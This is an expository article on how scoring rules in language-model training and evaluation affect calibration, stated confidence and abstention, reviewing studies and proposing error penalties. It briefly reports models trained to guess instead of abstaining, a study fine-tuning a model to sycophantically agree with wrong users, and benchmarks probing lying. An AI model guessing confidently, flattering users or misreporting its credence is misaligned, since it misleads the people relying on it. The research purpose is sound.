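# Accuracy measures that reward honest uncertainty in trained language models

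## What is scored and what honest uncertainty means

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution learned from a large body of text. Developers train the model further so that it answers questions well. Much of this training uses a rule that gives each answer a score and an algorithm that makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the model is unsure, as it is on many questions, it may guess, abstain (for example, by writing "I don't know"), or give an answer together with a probability that the answer is correct. Which of these it learns to do depends considerably on how the rule scores each one, so a designer who wants the model to express uncertainty has to decide early what counts as a good response when the model is unsure.

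On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the same company's GPT-5-mini. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. Choosing between them by accuracy therefore favors o4-mini, even though it guesses instead of abstaining.

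### Easy, medium and hard questions

Suppose a model is asked 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard questions, and its best answers are right 90%, 60% and 20% of the time, respectively. If it answers everything, it gets 170 right and 130 wrong. If it abstains on the hard questions, it gets 150 right and 50 wrong. If it answers only the easy ones, it gets 90 right and 10 wrong. Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, is 57%, 50% and 30% in the three cases. Answering everything scores highest, and would still do so if only 1% of the hard answers were right, because plain accuracy gives zero credit for both wrong answers and abstentions.

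Answering the hard questions adds 20 correct answers and 80 wrong ones. In *The Will to Believe* (1896), William James argued that believing truth and shunning error are separate commandments, and that a person may rank either one first, depending on what they hope for and fear. On this view, whether the extra answers are a good trade depends on the scorer's own preference between gaining truth and avoiding error.

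Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's guidance ranks a correct answer above abstaining and abstaining above a wrong answer, but it does not quantify the differences. It therefore does not set an error penalty, which is the number of points lost for a wrong answer when a correct answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0.

### Where a model's doubt can show

A language model's answers often vary when it is asked the same question many times. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use this variation to measure the model's confidence. They collect many responses and have a second model reduce each to a short standard answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same. The confidence is the share of responses that give the most common answer, so if 70 out of 100 amount to "Paris", it is 0.7. When a model answers a multiple-choice question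 with a single letter, sampling is unnecessary, because the probability the model gives each letter is the share that letter would get with unlimited sampling.

A model can also express doubt through stated confidence, the probability it gives that its answer is correct ("I am 80% sure"), and through its choice to answer or abstain. Users of commercial models usually see only these two. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that token probabilities, stated confidence and behaviour are not interchangeable, and experiments support this.

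Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence, and only afterwards told them they could either send each answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Kumaran measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect). Across four models and two sets of multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters scored between 0.62 and 0.80, and numerical stated confidence scored between 0.51 and 0.68. Stated confidence predicted which answers the model would later withhold much better than it predicted which were correct, while the letter probabilities mostly predicted both about equally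 well.

Stated confidence could predict abstention very well even if it were only a noisy estimate of whether the answer is correct, because the model might abstain whenever that confidence falls below some cut-off. To test this, Kumaran removed from stated confidence whatever it shared with the letter probabilities. The remainder still predicted abstention but had almost no relation to correctness. This supports the view that stated confidence partly measures a readiness to commit to an answer, though the test depends on the assumption that letter probabilities capture the model's evidence.

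A model's decision to abstain can also be inconsistent with its stated confidence. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models in the prompt the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, against 1 point for a correct answer. The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose. On a very hard exam, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of about 51%, but when the penalty was 10 points or more, its decisions matched those implied by its stated confidence only 19% of the time. In contrast, when Kalai and colleagues wrote the reward for abstaining into SimpleQA questions, the four larger models they tried abstained more as that reward rose. The two experiments used different models, questions and wording of the stakes, any of which could explain the different results.

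A claim that a model "is calibrated" is incomplete until it specifies how the model's confidence was measured, such as from its written percentages or its token probabilities. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to answer questions that require combining several documents. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, while the average probability of the tokens in its answers had an AUROC of 0.72. A designer who looked only at the written percentages would conclude that the model could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

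### Honest, calibrated, accurate

Credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A model's reported confidence is honest if it matches the model's credence, and calibrated if it matches how often answers given with that confidence are correct. Accuracy depends only on the answer. The literature does not always separate these properties. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) lists several competing definitions of honesty, one of which includes calibration. The narrower definition given here is more useful for choosing a score, because a score can improve one of these properties without changing the others.

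Suppose half of the model's samples on a hard question from the running example agree on one answer, and treat that share as a credence of 0.5. Answers of this kind are right 20% of the time. If the model writes "50%", it is honest but badly calibrated. If it writes "20%", because it learned in training that it usually gets questions on this topic wrong, it is calibrated but, on a strict reading, misreports its credence. In both cases the answer itself may be right.

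Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, call a model honest if it can put into words everything it represents internally and does not misrepresent any of it. They note that a model could be calibrated but dishonest if it imitated a well-calibrated person. Their training data show how a milder version of this might arise. They taught GPT-3 to state its confidence in its arithmetic, using its average accuracy on each type of problem as the target. Even 10 × 10 = 100 could therefore have a low confidence target, because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong. They thought misrepresentation unlikely if the calibration held up on varied questions, but it did so only in part. The stated confidence clearly beat a constant guess on one new set of questions and only matched it on another.

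One could reply that a model that has learned to write "20%" thereby has a credence of 0.2, and that its samples are what mislead. The definition of honesty doesn't rule this out, so anyone testing for honesty has to say which measurement represents the credence. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the spread of samples, so "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses a separate prompt to elicit what the model believes and compares that with what it says in a situation that encourages lying. By this measure, larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

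Anyone with access to the model can compute the sampling measure without knowing the right answer. The measure also allows for what Yona and colleagues call honest mistakes, where every sample agrees, the model reports high confidence, and the answer is false. The model has to learn more to avoid these mistakes, because it is already reporting its confidence honestly.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives confidence p, a fraction p are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

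ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose the model in the running example answers everything and states 95%, 75% and 50% on the three kinds of question.

| Questions | Stated confidence | Right | Gap (points) | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 90% | 5 | 1.7 |
| Medium | 75% | 60% | 15 | 5.0 |
| Hard | 50% | 20% | 30 | 10.0 |
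| **ECE** | | | | **16.7** |

The ECE is 16.7 percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from overconfidence on the medium and hard questions. If the model wrote 90%, 60% and 20%, the ECE would be zero. But it would also be almost zero if the model wrote 57%, its overall accuracy, on every question. Yona and colleagues make the same point with a model that is right 60% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.6. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell good answers from bad. Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel within a bin, and the ECE depends on where the bin boundaries fall.

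A model can have a low ECE and still be poor at sorting right answers from wrong ones, which abstention depends on. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues with good calibration and an AUROC of 0.71, typical of published results, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% required withholding 52% of the correct answers. Proper scoring rules, under which an honest probability earns the best expected score, do distinguish the constant 57% from the informative figures. All these measures need only a confidence and a right-or-wrong verdict for each answer, yet Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

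### What each stage of training scores

Pretraining, the first and longest stage, scores predictions of the next token. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the training text. A token given probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one given 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Misplaced confidence directly increases this loss. Nakkiran and colleagues imagine a model that puts 70% of its probability on its favourite answer across a set of questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. Lowering that probability to 60% would cut the loss by about 0.02 per question, and they argue that pretraining should make such easy improvements. The argument applies to the sampling channel, not to percentages the model might write out, and it assumes the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is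 to end up at each answer.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) scores whole responses. Lambert (2025) describes the process in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a model that can follow instructions, collect people's preferences between responses, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. They then adjust the language model towards responses that the reward model rates highly. The score for an honest "I'm not sure" therefore depends on the raters' preferences.

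Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) bases the reward on a check rather than on preference. The reward is usually 1 if the final answer matches the known correct one and 0 otherwise. This works very well for raising accuracy. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and for keeping to a set format, and its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the reward doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from a well-founded answer, or "I don't know" from a wrong answer, which Damani and colleagues identify as the weakness of the method.

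Many RLVR systems, DeepSeek-R1-Zero included, use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It draws a group of answers to one prompt and computes an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the comparison doesn't change the model. Suppose the model samples ten responses to a hard question from the running example, of which two are right, seven are wrong and one is "I don't know". Under the 1-or-0 reward, the group mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Each right answer gets an advantage of +2, while the wrong answers and the "I don't know" each get −0.5.

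## Check what fine-tuning has done to calibration

Designers usually start from a model that has already been fine-tuned, often with a reward under which a wrong answer and an "I don't know" get the same advantage, as in the GRPO example. Most published measurements suggest that such training damages calibration. But they cover different models, tasks and ways of measuring confidence, and in several of them a change in accuracy explains much of the change in ECE.

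### Early measurements on multiple-choice questions

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects, before and after post-training, the stages (including RLHF) that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The ECE of the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the answer letters rose from 0.007 to 0.074, so they went from almost exact to about seven percentage points off on average.

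A year earlier, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic had found something similar in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Their pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, especially the larger ones. After RLHF, models of the same kind looked badly overconfident, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this. Applying a temperature means dividing the logarithms of the probabilities by that number, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. At 2.5, a 95–5 split between two options becomes roughly 76–24, with the same option still ahead. RLHF therefore seems to have exaggerated the differences between options without destroying the information in them.

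Both results concern single answer letters, so they do not settle whether a model is calibrated when it writes its answers out in words.

### Why pretraining should calibrate written answers

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this with their sampling measure on up to 10,000 questions from each of four sets: TriviaQA (trivia), SimpleQA, GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics). For each question they put five solved examples in the prompt, drew 50 responses at temperature 1, and grouped them by meaning. They counted the model's answer as correct if the largest group matched the reference answer. They measured the gap between confidence and accuracy with a smoothed version of ECE. The study included more than 650 evaluations, on models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters.

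Pretraining never scores these groups, so it is not obvious why their shares should match accuracy. The explanation that Nakkiran and colleagues offer has three steps. Take all the questions on which a model puts a share c of its probability on its favourite answer, and suppose that answer is right a fraction a of the time. Now multiply the probability of every wording of the favourite answer by e^τ, and rescale so that the total is still 1. The average cross-entropy loss changes by

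change in loss = ln(1 − c + c·e^τ) − a·τ

At τ = 0 the slope of this expression is c − a. If the model is overconfident (c above a), a small negative τ lowers the loss. If it is underconfident, a small positive τ lowers it. If c equals a, no adjustment lowers the loss. In the earlier example, where c = 0.7 and a = 0.6, the best adjustment multiplies the favourite's wordings by about 0.64. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that, for any way of grouping responses, a model is perfectly calibrated on the favourite group exactly when no adjustment of this kind reduces its loss.

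The second step is the assumption that pretraining makes every easy improvement of this kind. Earlier theoretical work proves a similar but weaker statement about training a model slightly larger than the one needed to represent the adjustment. The assumption is plausible because it does not require the model to be the best possible overall.

A language model can only change the probability of eventually answering "Paris" by changing the probabilities of individual tokens, beginning with the first. To do this, it needs to estimate how likely it is to end up at "Paris" given the text so far. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if such estimates are available throughout the response, the adjustment is easy, in the sense that a small extra circuit can carry it out. They do not prove that training would find this circuit. So although the equivalence between calibration and loss is proven, the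 claim that pretraining produces calibrated answers is still a conjecture with partial theoretical support.

The conjecture makes a prediction that anyone can check without an answer key. A base model (one that has only been pretrained) should be calibrated where it can easily learn to predict its own final answers from the question alone. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, to output the distribution of the model's answers. They tested five Qwen2.5 base models and three response styles on GSM8K. The models were well calibrated where the adapter predicted their answers well. Calibration error was high mainly when the model reasoned at length before answering.

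### Base models, instruct models and chains of thought

Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, including models with a billion parameters or fewer. Calibration error showed no relation to accuracy. A weak model that is often wrong can still give each answer about as often as that answer is correct.

Instruct models, which developers have post-trained to follow instructions, were often miscalibrated and usually overconfident. Their training differs in many ways, so comparisons within one model family are the most informative. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base Mistral-7B model with two fine-tuned versions. One had been through supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example responses with the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. The other had also been through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of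 preferred and rejected responses. The base and supervised versions were reasonably calibrated, and the DPO version was significantly worse. This suggests that the training objective was the cause, since teaching a model to follow instructions did little damage while the loss remained a proper one. However, the comparison covers only one family, and the DPO stage also used different data.

Even without reinforcement learning, base models became underconfident when they wrote out a chain of thought on mathematics problems. Suppose that 25 of 50 chains arrive at 42 and the other 25 arrive at various wrong numbers. The measured confidence is 0.5, but if the most common answer is almost always right on such problems, accuracy is close to 1. Instruct models with a chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. These results fit the theory, because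 a model that needs to work through a problem cannot predict its answer before it starts. Comparing a base model that answers at once with a fine-tuned model that reasons first therefore mixes the effects of reasoning and fine-tuning.

### What verifiable rewards do

RLVR replaces the cross-entropy loss with a reward for being right, which changes how often the model should give each answer. Suppose that, given everything the model has learned, "Vienna" has a 60% chance of being the correct answer to a question and "Graz" has a 40% chance. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model puts 0.6 on Vienna and 0.4 on Graz. Sampling in those proportions is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, whereas always writing "Vienna" is right 60% of the time. A 1-or-0 reward therefore favours always giving the most likely answer, even when the evidence for it is weak.

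*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument along these lines. Expected accuracy is the sum of the probabilities of all correct responses, so a model can maximise it by putting all its probability on one of them. The paper also states that every optimum has this form, which is too strong, because a model that spreads all its probability over several correct responses does equally well. The argument therefore shows only that collapsing onto a single response is one way to maximise the reward. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) traces the calibration loss under GRPO-style training to advantages that depend on reward alone, so that two correct answers in the same group get the same advantage however confident the model was in each.

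These arguments concern the probabilities of responses. RLVR does not score the percentages a model writes, so only experiments can show what happens to stated confidence. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, with RLVR on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining several documents, and asked for its confidence only during evaluation. They also trained a version on mathematics and repeated the HotpotQA training with two other models. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics using GRPO, with its extended thinking mode off, and measured both its stated confidence and the probability of the tokens it wrote. The table gives each figure before and after training.

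| Study, model and training data | Tested on | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Stated | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Same model | Six other sets | Stated | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Three maths sets | Stated | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.47 |
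| Same model | Five other sets | Stated | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.52 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, HotpotQA | Six other sets | Stated | 47.8% → 50.8% | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.56 → 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | Six other sets | Stated | 62.8% → 65.5% | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.59 → 0.62 |
| Ma and colleagues: Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Five maths sets | Token probability | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.80 → 0.75 |
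| Same model | Five maths sets | Stated | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.61 → 0.53 |

RLVR appears to have improved calibration in the first row and harmed it in the second. Both readings are correct. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy to ECE gives average confidence. On both HotpotQA and the other sets, training raised this average by about seven points, from about 93% to about 100%. Accuracy rose by 23 points on HotpotQA, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank by 16 points there, but accuracy hardly moved on the other sets, so the gap grew by six.

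Individual tests follow the same pattern. On GSM8K, the HotpotQA-trained model's accuracy rose from 73.5% to 80.1% and its ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.20. On MATH-500, which is harder, its accuracy fell from 46.8% to 38.6% and its ECE rose from 0.49 to 0.61. A model that always claims certainty will seem well calibrated on questions it usually gets right. On CommonsenseQA, where the model was right 91% of the time, its ECE was only 0.09.

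AUROC is more informative here. The trained model scored 0.50, which is chance level, both on HotpotQA and on average across the other sets. But the base model had scored only 0.54, so its stated confidence carried very little information even before RLVR. The other two models showed almost no harm outside the training task. OLMo-2's confidence and accuracy each rose by about three points on the six other sets, which left its ECE unchanged, and Qwen3-8B's confidence became slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

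The prompt also affects calibration. When Damani and colleagues told the HotpotQA-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a percentage, its ECE on the six other datasets fell from 0.46 to 0.39, about the level of the base model. On HotpotQA itself, ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Ma and colleagues present their results as evidence that RLVR makes calibration worse, although ECE fell for both token probabilities and stated confidence. They rely on positive calibration error, which adds up only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. Under the formula they give, this measure drops some terms from the ECE sum, so it can never be larger than ECE. Yet 0.362 is well above the ECE of 0.248 reported for the same model. They must have calculated positive calibration error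 in some other way, and the rise is hard to interpret without knowing how.

Their better evidence is that average confidence on one competition exam, AIME 2024, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training, while AUROC fell in both channels on the mathematics sets as a whole. But in their coding experiments, AUROC rose after GRPO on all three benchmarks, in one case from 0.66 to 0.79. RLVR seems to raise confidence fairly reliably, but whether the remaining differences in confidence become less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones depends on the task.

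### What preference training does

With RLHF, the reward model may itself favour confident wording. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models used with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard RLHF algorithm) often prefer high-confidence responses regardless of whether they are correct.

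If the reward model adds 0.2 to any response that sounds certain, a response gains the same 0.2 whether it has a 90% or a 10% chance of being right. Training then favors confident wording on every question. Leng and colleagues responded by including stated confidence in the reward model's training data, so that the reward model could learn to treat confident errors differently from confident correct answers.

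van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, provide some before-and-after figures. They gave two models that had already been through post-training a further round of RLHF with PPO, and computed ECE from the probabilities of the answer tokens. On GSM8K it rose from 42.9% to 51.2% for a version of Qwen2.5-7B, and from 12.2% to 17.8% for the smaller Gemma 2 2B.

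Accuracy fell at the same time as these apparently large losses of calibration. Qwen's dropped by 6.9 points, which accounts for most of the 8.4-point rise in ECE if the model was overconfident throughout. On MultiArith, a set of easier arithmetic problems, Gemma's accuracy barely changed, at about 98%, while its ECE rose from 7.4% to 12.7%. Overconfidence can add no more to ECE than the model's error rate, because confidence cannot exceed 100%. With an error rate of about 2%, at least ten of those 12.7 points must come from confidence that was too low. In this case further RLHF made the model more underconfident, which the usual account of RLHF does not predict.

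The right remedy for poor calibration depends on whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. Van Niekerk and colleagues propose a method that rewards a model for confidence in its own answers. Although this could encourage overconfidence, it cut Gemma's ECE from 16.1% to 5.1% on ARC Easy, a set of elementary science questions, with accuracy steady at 97%. By the same reasoning as before, Gemma must have been underconfident there, so it needed to become more confident. The experiment also used PPO, which shows that PPO does not inherently harm calibration.

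Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, deliberately tried to damage calibration by training Qwen3-8B to agree with users who are wrong. The training used GRPO with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words that express certainty. On 1,000 MMLU questions, the ECE of the letter probabilities was 0.097 before training and 0.103 after it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). A control model fine-tuned on ordinary trivia questions with correct answers had an ECE of 0.099, which was also not significantly different from the sycophantic model's (p = 0.41).

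This result is a reason not to assume that any bad reward will ruin calibration, but it is weak evidence that sycophancy training is harmless. The 95% interval for the final ECE runs from 0.082 to 0.135, so the test could easily have missed a rise of 0.02 or 0.03. The training may also have been too mild to show an effect. Qwen3-8B corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts before training began, and a penalty for moving away from the original model limited how far training could shift it. The test also measured which letters the model favoured in a multiple-choice exam, whereas the reward was for what it wrote in conversation.

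Sahoo then fitted a simple correction to the letter probabilities on 200 held-out questions. On the other 800, the sycophantic model's ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.042. The correction resembles the temperature adjustment of Kadavath and colleagues. When post-training distorts the probabilities in a regular way, a designer may be able to undo the distortion without retraining.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained with RLHF were often better calibrated in the percentages they wrote than in their probabilities. The format of the conversation also affects confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that instruct models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. A tester who puts the answer in the user's turn for one model and in the assistant's turn for another could mistake the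 resulting difference in confidence for an effect of training.

### The loss of "I don't know"

If a model is allowed to abstain, a more direct sign of damage is that it stops abstaining. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues built AbstentionBench in 2025 to measure this, using 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, missing details or false premises. They tested 20 leading models and found that fine-tuning for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which are the main focus of such training.

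In the same year, Song, Shi and Zhao reported a larger effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They altered solvable mathematics problems to make them unanswerable, and found that standard reinforcement fine-tuning could reduce a model's refusal rate by more than 80%. When they made such problems 10% of the training data and rewarded the model for declining to answer them, much of the appropriate refusal returned, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

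The GRPO formula suggests how the loss happens. In the earlier example, "I don't know" got a negative advantage only because two of the ten responses were right. On a question that the model never gets right, abstaining is not penalised. A model trained only on solvable problems is therefore never penalised for abstaining on impossible ones. If it stops abstaining on them, it must have carried over a general habit of answering from the problems it could solve. That would also explain why a modest number of unanswerable problems in training helps so much.

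### Evidence that reasoning models are better calibrated

Yoon, Kim and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, also from 2025. They compared six reasoning models with counterparts that do not reason at length, on six datasets, and the reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. They attribute this to behaviour in the long chain of thought, such as trying alternatives and going back over earlier steps, which lets the models revise their confidence before stating it.

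This need not contradict the results for RLVR. Yoon and colleagues compared finished models, whose training differed in more than the reward. Their reasoning models could also write at length before giving a percentage, whereas Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA-trained model averaged only 92 tokens per response. When Damani and colleagues prompted it to analyse its uncertainty, the average rose to 224 tokens and the ECE improved, as Yoon and colleagues' explanation would predict. But more reasoning does not always help. Mei, Zhang and colleagues, in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), found that reasoning models are still overconfident, and that deeper reasoning can make them more so. Together, these results suggest that time to reflect can improve stated confidence, but that a reward for correctness alone does nothing to ensure the model uses the time that way.

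It is unclear how well these findings apply to the largest current models. The training experiments described here used models with two to eight billion parameters. GPT-4 is the main exception, and the recent model reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed do not cover calibration. Anyone working with a larger model will have to measure its calibration themselves.

### When lost calibration is an improvement

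Kalai and colleagues argue that a well-aligned model *should* be poorly calibrated, in one sense of the word. Suppose a sentence begins "Adam Kalai was born on" and the training text never gives the date. In ordinary text a date follows such words, so a model that imitates text faithfully will write one. With no information about the date, it will spread its probability over the whole year and be wrong nearly every time. A model that writes "I don't know" imitates the text less faithfully but is a better source of information.

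They make this precise by linking the writing of false statements to the task of recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts from the training distribution and half are random errors. A language model can serve as a classifier for this test if one counts a text as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a cut-off, which they set at 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Their theorem states that

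error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − (valid texts ÷ possible errors) − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to all texts above the cut-off and their total probability in the training distribution. The ratio of valid texts to errors is small for facts such as birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

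Suppose the classifier is wrong on 20% of items because many of the dates are impossible to learn. If the model is calibrated in this sense, with δ near zero, it must write falsehoods at least about 40% of the time. To bring its error rate down to zero, it needs a δ of about 0.4, which means it must depart from the distribution it was trained on.

The sampling measure has the same issue. If a model responds "I don't know" in all 50 samples, those responses form one group with a share of 1, and that group does not match the reference answer. Unless the tester sets abstentions aside, the model will appear certain and wrong, even though it has done what a cautious designer would want. A model that always answers "Vienna" is also right more often than one that spreads its samples 60–40, and its calibration error matters only to someone who treats agreement between samples as a sign of how likely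 the answer is to be correct.

Kalai's argument justifies a loss of calibration only where that loss makes falsehoods rarer. It does not justify the results on the six other sets in the first HotpotQA experiment, where accuracy stayed at about 54% while stated confidence rose to nearly 100%. The argument also does not apply to stated confidence in general, because a model can decline to invent a birthday and still, if pressed for a guess, give that guess a probability of 1 in 365.

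### A diagnostic procedure

A designer can check a fine-tuned model in an afternoon or so, provided that an earlier version is available for comparison.

1. Choose at least three sets of questions: some like those used in fine-tuning, some from unrelated subjects, and some that have no answer. Give both versions of the model the same prompts and the same room to reason, and make sure that both see their own answers in the same position in the conversation.

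2. For each question, record the stated confidence, the share of samples that agree (50 samples at temperature 1 match the method of Nakkiran and colleagues), and whether the model abstained. Set the abstentions aside before computing calibration, and report how often they occur on answerable and unanswerable questions separately.

3. For each set and each kind of confidence, write down accuracy, average confidence, ECE and AUROC for both versions. If average confidence has risen by more than accuracy, the model has moved towards overconfidence, even if it was underconfident before and its ECE has improved. If ECE has changed while average confidence has stayed the same, look first at accuracy.

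4. Put an interval around each difference by resampling the questions. With 1,000 questions, a change in ECE of 0.01 is well within the noise.

5. Fit a temperature or a similar correction on a few hundred held-out questions, and test it on the rest, including the unrelated subjects. If the ECE falls and the AUROC is respectable, the confidence was mainly on the wrong scale, and the correction may be enough. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, rescaling cannot help, because the confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. The designer then needs a different way of reading the model's confidence, or a training score that gives the model a reason to report it.

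## Set the penalty for wrong answers when the model may abstain

Abstaining can improve a model's score only if a wrong answer scores worse than no answer. How much worse it should score depends on the scorer's values. Philosophers studying when to believe a claim and when to suspend judgment worked out what those values imply long before language models existed. Answering a question corresponds to full belief in the answer, and abstaining to suspending judgment.

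### When a belief is worth holding

James held that people may rank gaining truth and avoiding error differently, but he put no numbers on either. Richard Pettigrew does so in *Jamesian epistemology formalised*, drawing on earlier work by Carl Hempel, Isaac Levi and Kenny Easwaran. Believing something true is worth R, believing something false costs W, and suspending judgment is worth 0. Someone who cares more about gaining truth sets R above W, and someone who cares more about avoiding error sets W above R. A person with credence c in a claim then expects belief to be worth

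c × R − (1 − c) × W

This is positive, and so better than suspending judgment, when

c > W ÷ (R + W)

For example, if R = 1 and W = 2, the person should believe the claim when their credence is above 2/3. Only the ratio of W to R matters, so a designer can fix R, the reward for a correct answer, at 1. W is then the error penalty, and W ÷ (R + W) is the confidence threshold. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability of being correct is above this threshold.

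Pettigrew also shows that a low penalty can reward contradiction. Someone who believes both a claim and its negation is sure to be right once and wrong once, for a total of R − W. If W is larger than R, the total is negative, so suspending judgment on both is always better. If R is larger, the total is positive, so someone who values truth highly enough has no such reason to avoid contradicting themselves.

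On a yes-or-no test question, a penalty below 1 never makes abstaining the better choice, because the likelier answer always has a probability of at least 0.5. With k options, the likeliest answer has a probability of at least 1/k, so the penalty must exceed 1/(k − 1), or 1/3 for four options, before abstaining can be better. If the question lists no options, any penalty above zero can make abstaining the better choice.

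The threshold assumes that the person maximises expected value. Pettigrew also considers the Hurwicz criterion, which scores an option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes and ignores how likely each is. One of his examples has nine competing hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, and W is three times R. If nothing favours any of them, each has a credence of 1/9, far below the threshold of 0.75. Yet someone who puts more than three quarters of the weight on the best outcome will pick one and believe it. A steep penalty therefore doesn't guarantee caution. It produces the intended threshold only if the model has learned to maximise its expected score, and whether it learns to do so depends on the training algorithm.

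### The same threshold in engineering

Engineers use the same rule for machines that classify patterns, such as printed characters, and may reject an input they cannot identify. C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* is the standard reference. Chow's rule gives a cost to each outcome and rejects the input when the probability of the likeliest class is below

(cost of error − cost of rejection) ÷ (cost of error − cost of correct answer)

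If an error costs W, a rejection costs 0 and a correct answer "costs" −R, this becomes W ÷ (R + W).

Kalai and colleagues, who cite Chow, work in the opposite direction. They choose a threshold t and calculate the penalty that produces it:

penalty = t ÷ (1 − t)

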